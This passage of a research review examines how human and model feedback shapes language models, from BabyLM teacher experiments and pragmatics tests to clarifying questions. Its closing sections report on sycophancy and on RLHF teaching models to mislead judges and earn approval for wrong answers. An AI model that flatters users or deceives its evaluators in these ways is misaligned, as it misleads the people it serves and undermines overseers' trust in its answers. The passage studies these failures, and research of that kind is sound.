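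To test this, Zhao and colleagues took 50 maths and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them, using either InstructGPT's labelling instructions or a simple request to pick the better answer. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Because a model made these choices, the experiment doesn't establish what human labellers would have chosen. The researchers also didn't train a model on the choices to see whether its reasoning got worse.

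The remedy may require little extra feedback. If judges also score a few answers numerically, the guaranteed gap can shrink to a constant factor. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of circuits. Judges could also flag especially bad answers or say how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Developers have often collected this information and then discarded it.

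The theorem assumes that post-training can't create new circuits, so it is no evidence for the selection view. It shows that even a model with all the necessary abilities may not learn from preferences which one to use. (Researchers disagree about whether rewards from automatic checks can create new abilities.)

### A teacher for small models

When a large model shows a new ability after feedback, researchers can't rule out that it learned the ability from its pretraining text. They can control for this better by training small models on a known collection of text. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, asks participants to do this with no more than 100 million words. By one estimate, children hear between 100 million and a billion words by the age of 13.

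In 2025, the BabyLM Challenge added an Interaction track, in which a larger model could act as a teacher. The teacher could write corrections or give scores but could not share its parameters or token probabilities with the student (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The student could read up to 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write up to 100 million of its own.

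*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) won this track with a model that learned to tell stories. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on ten passes through 90 million words of text and saved copies along the way. They then used reinforcement learning on six of these copies, which had been trained on between 20 million and 900 million words, including repetitions. Each copy wrote 331,200 continuations of the same fairy-tale opening. A teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored every story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity.

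After this training, the copy that had seen 90 million words averaged a total score of 2.3 out of 9, higher than the 500-million-word copy had scored before any feedback. The researchers conclude that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as another 410 million words of prediction.

The million "words" seem to be the teacher's scores, because three scores for each of 331,200 stories make 993,600. A score with four possible values carries at most two bits, so one student's feedback totalled at most about 250 kilobytes. This fits the calculation for InstructGPT. A small amount of feedback concentrated on one kind of behaviour can affect it as much as a huge amount of general text.

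But the comparison favours feedback in several ways. Llama both trained the student and scored the result, so the student may have learned to write what Llama scores highly without writing stories that people would like better. The researchers had adjusted the teacher's instructions to match their own judgements, but they didn't ask people to evaluate the final stories. A length bonus could also make up as much as 29% of the reward before the KL penalty. The 500-million-word copy had never practised this task, and the two copies' equal scores on it don't mean that they had learned equally much about anything else.

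Reinforcement learning also took more computing time than pretraining, though it involved far fewer words. The student wrote about 20 million words during reinforcement learning, which took 20 hours on one graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than 10 processor-hours.

Feedback hardly helped the copy trained on only 20 million words. It learned to write longer stories, but their scores stayed close to zero. The copies trained on 90 million and 200 million words improved most, while the 900-million-word copy improved less but still wrote the best stories. The researchers estimated that feedback starts to help between 20 million and 50 million words. A teacher can only reward good stories if the student sometimes writes one, so this result supports the idea that feedback builds on what the model has already learned from prediction.

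Outside storytelling, little changed. BLiMP, a standard grammar test, checks whether a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". Scores stayed about the same after feedback. On a test of keeping track of which objects are in which boxes, the 900-million-word copy improved slightly, from 30.3% to 33.1%, where guessing would give 20%. The teacher had not rewarded this ability directly, but Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that telling a coherent story also requires keeping track of characters and objects.

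In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model rewrite a student model's replies in conversation. They then trained the student on pairs of original and rewritten replies, with the rewrite treated as the better one. The student's later replies were more grammatical and followed more naturally from the earlier conversation. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level gave little further benefit.

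This teacher supplied good sentences as well as judgements, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra text. Salhan and colleagues also found that students trained on fewer than 100 million words tended to repeat themselves or become incoherent in conversation, and didn't benefit consistently from rewards. Models therefore seem to need more text for some tasks than for others before feedback helps.

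### Rewards for getting a message across

A teacher's opinion of a story differs from the feedback people get when they use language for a purpose. If someone asks for water and gets it, the request worked, whether or not anyone liked the wording. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried to reproduce this with two models. A speaker reads a passage and summarises it for a listener, which has to answer a question using only the summary. The speaker's reward is higher the more closely the listener's answer matches the correct one. The listener doesn't learn, so the two models can't develop a private code together.

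The researchers first checked whether this reward contained any information about grammar. The more they scrambled the words in a passage, the worse the listener's answers got. Removing all the common function words, such as "the" and "of", did only minor harm. A speaker would therefore have some reason to use normal word order, but much less reason to include every function word.

A speaker trained almost from scratch learned nothing from the game. It first learned to predict 70 million tokens of text, then alternated between prediction and the game. Its reward never rose, and its summaries soon turned into nonsense.

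A speaker that started from a fully pretrained model learned to convey more information, mainly by copying more of the passage. Its summaries grew from about half the passage's length to more than 70%. When the researchers penalized length heavily, the speaker began leaving out function words. Penalizing text to which the listener assigned low probability changed its style much less.

Neither version improved the speaker's grammar, as measured by errors in its summaries and by BLiMP. This is weak evidence against learning from communication, because training lasted only 240 steps and the model's BLiMP scores were close to chance from the start. The change in style is more informative. Training rewarded successful communication, and the speaker learned ways to communicate that didn't require better grammar.

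Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, used a model trained on 10 million words of real conversations between children and their caregivers. They trained it further with DPO on 18,000 caregiver utterances, each paired with the child's actual reply as the better answer and a random child's utterance as the worse one.

The model then had to pick the real reply in conversations it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.4%. When replies written by a Llama model replaced the children's, accuracy reached only 64.9%. The Llama replies looked plausible but were apparently a poor guide to how children talk.

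Padovani and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with four rewards, most of which compared the student's reply with one from a teacher model. All four slightly reduced the student's accuracy at picking the real reply, and some of the training runs were unstable. None of the methods meaningfully improved grammar. BLiMP scores stayed between 55% and 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

Nobody judged this model's own replies. DPO only contrasted the children's replies with other text. The experiment therefore shows that training on contrasts can teach a model something about real conversation, but it doesn't show that interaction can. The advantage of the children's replies over Llama's is a concern for the other studies, because a model that simulates a person may leave out what a real person would have contributed.

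### Learning from parents' reactions

Caregivers rarely correct a child's grammar directly, but they may say "what?" when they don't understand, or build their own reply on the child's sentence. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) tested whether such reactions could teach grammar. Of the small-model experiments described here, this one is the closest to RLHF with human judges.

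Researchers pretrained very small language models on up to 10 million words of caregivers' speech, leaving out everything the children said. They then used recorded conversations to train reward models that predicted how a caregiver would react to a child's sentence. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language models produce sentences that would get a particular reaction.

The researchers estimated how each kind of reward changed the chance that a generated sentence was grammatical, according to an automatic classifier. The figures are changes in percentage points compared with the same models before feedback:

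| Rewarded reaction | Pretrained on 1 million words | Pretrained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the structure of the sentence | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver doesn't need to ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver acknowledges the sentence, as with "okay" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Caregiver responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

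The effect of acknowledgements was too small to distinguish from chance. Adults probably reuse a child's sentence structure more often when it is correct, so they reward good grammar without intending to. Staying close to the child's meaning had the opposite effect, perhaps because caregivers often repeat a faulty sentence in a corrected form. A reward model that measures only closeness in meaning would then favour the faulty sentence. Rewarding warmth led to longer sentences, which gave the model more opportunities for mistakes, although the estimates account for sentence length.

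None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test that uses words young children hear. The models produced more grammatical sentences but were no better at distinguishing correct sentences from incorrect ones. They may have learned to keep to safe patterns, as the selection view would predict. Samples from the model that learned from reused structures include "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey".

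The learning method itself could improve the test scores. When Liu and colleagues used an artificial reward for grammatical sentences, the models wrote better and scored higher on the tests. But they had trained that reward on sentences from the two tests, so the result shows only what very direct feedback could achieve. The tests also cover different mistakes from the ones children usually make, so they may miss some of what the models learned from caregivers.

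These reactions came from people, unlike Llama's scores for stories. But the caregivers were responding to children, not to the models, so a reward model had to predict how they would have reacted to each new sentence. Automatic tools had also labelled most of the reactions from the words alone, without the tone of voice, gestures and facial expressions that real caregivers use too.

### The competition results

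The BabyLM organisers compared models across a wide range of tests. Some measured performance on language tasks, and others measured how closely a model resembled people, for instance in which words it found hard to predict. Charpentier and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Feedback from a teacher | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, best version | No | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
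| Mayer Martins and colleagues' storyteller | Yes | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-2 with a teacher's corrections | Yes | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 | No | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |

The best text-only model was well ahead of the best model with a teacher. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) confirm in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in the Interaction track outperformed the models in the main text track. They closed the Interaction track as a separate competition, partly for that reason and partly because too few people had entered, but participants can still use a teacher in the text tracks.

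However, besides having no teacher, GPT-BERT has a different design from the other models and learns to fill in missing words as well as predict the next one. Comparing the three GPT-2 models is fairer. The two with a teacher did slightly better on average, but only because they scored higher on human-likeness. They scored about a point lower on language tasks. Better ways of learning from text have so far helped small models much more than feedback has.

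Across these experiments, feedback mostly changed the behaviour it rewarded. Models told stories that scored higher, chose more suitable replies, or wrote shorter or more grammatical sentences. Scores on grammar tests hardly changed unless the reward came from the tests themselves. The clearest sign of a wider benefit was a small improvement in keeping track of objects, seen in the storytelling experiment and in most of Padovani and colleagues' models. But one of the rewards Padovani and colleagues used cut the object-tracking score from 30.7% to 16.2%, so the benefit is not dependable.

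Small models are also an imperfect guide to large ones. InstructGPT's feedback was mostly in English, but it helped the model in other languages too because the model had already learned them in pretraining. A model trained on only 10 million words has learned much less, so the effects of feedback may generalize less widely than they would in a large model.

Most of these teachers were models because human judgements take a long time to collect. If a person took 30 seconds to read and score each of the 331,200 stories, training a single student would take 2,760 hours. But Llama had learned from an enormous amount of text, and its developers had also trained it on human preferences. When a student improves using Llama's scores, some of what it learns may come indirectly from that text. Llama also stayed the same throughout the training, whereas a person might get bored with a repeated trick,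 change their mind about what makes a good story, or notice a fault the instructions didn't mention.

None of these experiments can therefore show whether a human teacher would add something that a model teacher could not. A direct test would start with two copies of a model pretrained on known text. People would judge one copy's answers and a model would judge the other's, with the same instructions and number of judgements. Researchers would then compare the copies on abilities that neither teacher had rewarded.

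## Does feedback help a model grasp what a speaker means?

When a customer says "the same again, please", the bartender can identify the drink only by remembering what the customer had before. Speakers often rely on context like this, and Cheng and Cotterell have proved a limit on how well any system can recover a speaker's meaning without it.

### How much the words leave open

In Cheng and Cotterell's model, a speaker in a context *C* intends a meaning *M* and produces an utterance *U*, from which a listener tries to recover *M*. The context is everything other than the current utterance, including earlier conversation. They measure the listener's uncertainty as entropy, *H*, in bits. A choice between two equally likely meanings has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between four has 2 bits. The uncertainty that remains after hearing the words has two parts:

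$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part, *H*(*M*|*U*,*C*), is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context. The second, *I*(*M*;*C*|*U*), is the information about the meaning that only the context can supply. Suppose the bar sells four equally popular drinks. "The same again" gives no clue about which one the customer wants, so *H*(*M*|*U*) is 2 bits. A bartender who served the last round has no uncertainty, so the context supplies both bits.

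The first theorem turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If |*M*| is the number of possible meanings, the probability *p* of recovering the right one satisfies

$$p \leq 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|M| - 1)}$$

where *H*₂(*p*) is the entropy of an event with probability *p*. Because *p* appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. With four equally likely drinks, *p* = 0.25 gives *H*₂(*p*) = 0.811, and the right-hand side is 1 − (2 − 0.811)/1.585 = 0.25. At *p* = 0.30 the right-hand side is only 0.29, so an accuracy of 30% is impossible. The best possible accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing.

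The ceiling can also be higher than the best accuracy a listener could achieve. If the words narrowed the choice to two equally likely drinks, a listener without the context would be right at most half the time, but the formula would put the ceiling at 81%. A second theorem covers meanings that vary continuously, such as colours, by limiting how often a guess can fall within a chosen distance of the right one.

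### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that the listener can infer. For example, they can ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell selected 904,996 lines from an existing dataset of Chinese television subtitles. Each line had one spoken or dropped pronoun, and speakers dropped it in 20.3% of the lines. The researchers ran a sample of the lines through six models and trained small decoders to identify the pronoun from each model's internal activations.

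A simple baseline copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I". It was right 85% of the time, and none of the models did much better. The theorem's ceiling was 94% according to the paper's text and 93% according to its figure. The researchers calculated this ceiling by counting only 13 kinds of utterance, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a missing pronoun. The other words in a line could contain clues that this count ignores, so the true ceiling may be higher.

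The colour test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which one person described one of three colour chips, for instance as "darkish red", and another person picked the right chip. The decoders had only the description and had to estimate the colour. A guess counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target, in a colour space where each of three dimensions ran from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling was 70%, and every model fell below it. The human listeners had more context and an easier task, because they only had to choose which of the three chips best fit the description.

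No model can beat a correctly calculated ceiling, so these tests are mainly useful for measuring how much speakers leave to context. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues had reached a related result in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They studied formal languages, such as programming languages, and a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can reproduce the language's meanings with a finite number of checks. But they also constructed a class of languages in which values depend on the surrounding text, and proved that no finite number of checks is enough for these languages. They make no strong claim about human languages, and they studied what expressions denote, whereas Cheng and Cotterell studied what speakers intend.

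### What feedback can change

Cheng and Cotterell write that human feedback adds a signal about communicative success that raw text lacks. Yet their limit holds however a model was trained. Feedback can bring a model closer to that limit without raising it. Suppose 70% of the bar's customers drink beer. A new bartender who hears "the same again" could learn from complaints to pour beer, and would be right 70% of the time. To do better, the bartender would need to know something about this particular customer, not just hear more complaints.

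The ceiling rises only when the listener has more context at the time of use. A chatbot usually has some, such as the user's earlier messages, and this context can be text. The theorem therefore limits what a text-only system can infer from an isolated utterance, but it doesn't show that such a system must misunderstand people.

The experiments also don't rule out better results. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers think bigger ones might come closer to the ceiling. Three of the six models had learned from images as well as text, and two of those had been tuned to follow instructions, but the study did not compare otherwise identical models with and without feedback. It also covered only single turns, whereas a listener who isn't sure can ask in a longer conversation.

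Feedback could therefore help a model make better use of the context it has or teach it to ask for what is missing, and researchers have tested both.

### Answers that people leave unsaid

If Esther asks Juan to a party and he replies "I have to work", he means no. Linguists call an unstated meaning like this an implicature. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could tell if each of 600 such replies meant yes or no. For most models, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to a sentence ending "which means no" with the probability it assigned to the same sentence ending "which means yes". Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

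| Model | Type of training | Accuracy with no examples in the prompt | With five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Pretraining only | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere (52 billion) | Pretraining only | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot | Further training on conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 | One written instruction for each dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere Command (52 billion) | A separate instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
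| ChatGPT | A separate instruction for each example | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | A separate instruction for each example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2%, and GPT-4 matched them at 86.5% when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. Before that, it had got wrong an item in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus, and GPT-4 usually got this right when it reasoned step by step.

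The kind of later training mattered a great deal. Training on conversations did not help BlenderBot, and repeating a single instruction across a whole dataset did not help Flan-T5 much. Models trained on varied instructions did much better. The best evidence comes from the two Cohere models, which the researchers say differ only in that one was instruction-tuned. The tuned model scored about 10 points higher when given five examples, but hardly higher when given none. Ruis and colleagues found that examples with random labels worked just as well, so the examples mainly showed the model what form of answer to give.

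This is evidence for instruction tuning in general and can't show what human preferences contributed. OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained its models, and the researchers acknowledge that they ran no controlled test of the cause.

Larger models have continued to do better. In *Implicature in Interaction*, a 2025 comparison of five models, the larger ones came closer to human readings of implied meaning, while the smaller ones were weaker overall and uneven across types of message. The most demanding recent test comes from Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. They gave models statements that a speaker had implied and asked whether each was true:

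| Type of implied meaning | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Unstated causal links in news articles | 90% | 94% |
| Short dialogues from earlier test sets | 91% | 81% |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score on the "some" items is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because two models also scored 100% without seeing what the speaker had said. They could succeed by judging which statements were likely to be true. On the telephone conversations, all but one of the main models compared did worse than chance.

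The researchers then added a remark that cancelled the implied meaning. For example, a speaker who says "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the family plays there, but may then add that the house is taking up all their time. On the telephone conversations, people recognised the original implication and then revised it in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the best model. GPT-5.4 kept its original judgement 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but adjusted it correctly only 32% of the time after a relevant one.

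There were only 50 telephone items, and the human figures come from the averaged ratings of several people, which removes some individual mistakes. Still, the gap is large, and it is widest in natural conversation. All of these models had been instruction-tuned, so post-training had not closed the gap. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did not test whether post-training had narrowed it.

### Asking what the other person meant

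People infer what a speaker means, but they also use conversational grounding, such as asking for more detail or signalling that they are following. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how much grounding language models do.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and persuading someone to give to charity. At each turn taken by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages as clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgements or none of these. In one lesson, a student described being the leader of a class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked whether the student meant a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student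 and remarked on the responsibility.

On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain one of these three acts. GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question in the emotional support or persuasion conversations. It also chose different moments from the experts. Its average agreement with them on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.11 for both follow-ups and acknowledgements and close to zero for clarifying questions. Two people agreed with each other at only about 0.38 on the emotional support conversations, so there is often more than one good moment to ask.

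To look for a cause, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, first on demonstrations and then on preferences with DPO, and tested copies saved during training. Training on demonstrations had no clear effect on agreement with the human experts. Agreement fell for all three acts the longer the model trained on preferences.

After DPO, the Mistral model asked fewer follow-up questions, down from 20% of messages to 16%, but its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Its clarifying questions also rose, from 0.5% to 0.9%, although they were too rare for the change to mean much. The common summary that "preference training stops models asking questions" is therefore too simple, but the model's timing clearly got worse. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human feedback, the three acts became on average 7% less frequent after PPO and 12% less frequent after DPO,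 and agreement with people on when to use them fell by about 40%.

A likely reason is that, in the preference data used for the Mistral model, preferred answers included a question less often than rejected ones (13.8% versus 18.4%). This count included any kind of question, and the preferences were synthetic, so it doesn't directly measure what human judges think of clarifying questions.

Telling a model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. With a prompt encouraging all three acts, GPT-3.5's follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations rose from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%, but they were still poorly timed.

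### Why a judge might reject a good question

The benefit of a clarifying question comes later in the conversation, which a judge who compares single replies doesn't see. If one reply contains a recipe or a finished program and the other contains only a question, the first looks more helpful, even if it is based on a wrong guess about what the user meant.

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one 0, and having to answer a clarifying question subtracts 0.2. Answering immediately is worth 0.5 on average, while asking first and then answering correctly is worth 0.8. But a judge who scores only the first reply may still score the question 0, and a model trained on thousands of such comparisons learns to guess instead of asking.

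*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also removes common words such as "the", which the user didn't want. The other reply first asks about the user's requirements. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. A test of the finished program scored both replies at zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Only a reward that took the following turns into account clearly favoured the question.

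Letting judges hold whole conversations does not fully solve this. Anthropic's workers held such conversations in 2022, but at each turn they chose between two replies before seeing where either would lead. Judges may also be partly right to prefer direct answers, since unnecessary questions waste people's time. The reward has to distinguish questions that improve the eventual answer from those that don't.

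### Rewarding the whole conversation

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on questions that had proved useful. They paired everyday requests, such as one for a pasta recipe, with invented people with their own tastes and circumstances, for 25,500 combinations. GPT-4 saw each person's description and wrote an ideal personalised answer. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model could not see the description and had to question another model playing that person.

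The researchers simulated ten conversations for each training combination. They kept the conversation after which the original Mistral model assigned the ideal answer the highest probability, and trained the questioner to imitate its own side of it. This favored questions whose replies helped predict what the person would want, which is the kind of information that Cheng and Cotterell's context term measures. After two rounds, the trained model's final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

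A model trained only on questions tends to lose the ability to answer them. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on its own final answers. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead made it invent details, presumably because those answers used facts that had never come up in the conversation.

CollabLLM extended the idea to other kinds of reply. For each possible reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reward was the average score of the conversations that followed:

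$$\text{reward}(\text{reply}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{task success} + \text{interactivity} - \text{length penalty}\big]$$

A language model scored interactivity, and a penalty discouraged conversations that took the user a long time to read and write. The researchers used these rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO and DPO.

On a separate test, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. The reward had made the model more willing to ask for clarification without making it equally good at judging when clarification was needed.

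Wu and colleagues also tested their model on real people, which few studies of this kind have done. Each of 201 participants wrote a document with help from one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that CollabLLM had asked for information it already had.

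Later methods give each question its own reward. *SpeakRL*, a 2025 method, trains a model on 25,000 synthetic conversations and rewards both the decision to ask and the choice of question. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a reward for how well each question draws out the missing fact. A frozen model scores the questions, so the standard doesn't shift as the model in training changes. A separate bonus trains the model when to ask.

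These methods have not yet made models routinely ask for clarification. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant, so they knew exactly what was missing. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague requests. Larger models were not consistently better.

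Some of those requests may not have needed a clarifying question. One of the paper's examples omits the word "summarize" but keeps the article, the five bullet points and the focus on economics. Most people would guess the user wanted a summary, but the test counts a direct answer as a mistake. The evidence is stronger for requests that had also lost most of their details, such as "Help me work on this article".

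The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a map of possible conversations prepared in advance. Each question earned credit for the missing facts it obtained and for the quality of the answers it eventually led to, and the training favoured questions that did better than the alternatives at the same point. The table shows how often each version asked a question:

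| Version of the model | Requests missing most details | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with a reward for each question | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask questions more often, but almost regardless of whether anything was missing. Training taught it to recognize when something was missing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can already ask and that post-training has discouraged them from doing so. The prompt's effect supports the first claim. They did not compare models before and after ordinary post-training, so the second depends on other evidence, such as Shaikh's experiments.

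The skill carried over only partly to a different set of ambiguous questions. There, the trained model asked a clarifying question 16% of the time, up from 1%. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, since they revealed a missing fact whenever the model asked the right question. Real people may give half an answer, change the subject or not know what they want.

A model that asks a good clarifying question may still give a poor answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the decision to ask separately from the answer that follows the user's reply. Even after models had learned to ask, their use of the reply remained the bottleneck.

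## Do judges' ratings track the world or only what judges notice?

A judge rating an answer has only the prompt, the answer and often a few minutes. An answer with a mistake the judge doesn't notice can get the same rating as a correct one. The reward depends on what the judge believes after reading the answer, so the facts matter only if they affect that belief. If the answer makes an unfamiliar claim about tax law, for example, the judge may have little to go on except how well it is written.

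### When a false answer earns more than "I don't know"

Suppose a judge gives 1 point to an answer that looks correct, 0 to one that looks wrong, and 0.3 to an honest "I don't know". The judge accepts every true answer and catches 60% of the false ones. A made-up false answer then has a 40% chance of getting through, so it earns 0.4 points on average, more than honesty does. If the made-up answer also has some chance *p* of being true, the average is

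$$p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.6p$$

which is more than 0.3 for every value of *p*. A model trained on these ratings would learn never to admit ignorance.

In general, a false answer scores higher on average than "I don't know" if the share of false answers that the judge misses is larger than the score for "I don't know". Here the judge would have to catch more than 70% of false answers for "I don't know" to score higher. Developers could also deduct a point for each false answer the judge catches. A false answer would then score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and guessing would score higher than "I don't know" only if the model had at least about a 42% chance of being right.

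The 60% can also change during training. Suppose the judge always catches clumsy false answers but never well-written ones with plausible figures. The well-written ones earn 1 point each, the same as true answers, so reinforcement learning makes them more common. The judge then catches a smaller share of false answers despite being just as careful as before.

Approval also becomes less informative. If half of a model's answers are true and the judge catches 60% of the false ones, 71% of the approved answers are true. If the judge catches only 35%, the figure is 61%.

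### Agreeing with the user

People may accept a false answer more readily if it agrees with what they already think. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user said they were "really not sure". If a user credited John Donne's poem "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant might discuss it as Plath's, even though it could name the right poet when asked.

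Those assistants are long out of date, but the researchers also examined which replies human judges preferred. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model predicted the judges' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply they preferred. But they were also more likely to prefer truthful replies, other things being equal, and no single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about six percentage points.

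In another experiment, crowdworkers who could not look anything up compared two replies to a common misconception. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the experiment shows what a very persuasive model could achieve, not what assistants normally wrote.

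Training on such judgements doesn't always increase sycophancy. In the same study, reinforcement learning increased some forms of it in Claude 2, while using the reward model to pick the best of several replies reduced others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition for an increase. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when this factor is larger, on average, for agreeing answers than for corrections.

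The result of training can depend on a few unusual answers. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction has a reward of 1. Most agreeing answers are unconvincing and have a reward of 0, but one in ten is very persuasive and has a reward of 3. Agreeing answers therefore have an average reward of 0.3, lower than that of corrections. With a strong KL penalty (β = 2), training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), the share rises to 85% because the persuasive answers become much more common.

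A developer who checked only typical answers would miss this. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this changed model behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep it from increasing.

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. Predicting text had taught even the base models to move towards an answer that somebody in the prompt had proposed, and a professor's opinion moved them more than that of a stranger who was usually wrong.

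Backing down in conversation was different. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants generally dropped more than half of their least confident correct answers, and most also dropped some of their most confident ones. In the Tülu 3 family, backing down was most common after training on demonstrations, and DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage of training. So a model can learn to back down by imitation, and preference training can reduce or increase the behaviour.

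Yao and colleagues also show that counting changed answers can mislead. Post-training made the models surer of their answers, so a wrong suggestion in the prompt changed fewer answers, even when the models gave the suggestion as much weight as before. This added confidence also makes wrong answers harder to correct. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy has not measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

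### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

A model can also mislead a judge who starts with no opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

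Training increased the judges' approval but hardly improved the answers. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that judges accepted:

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
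| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

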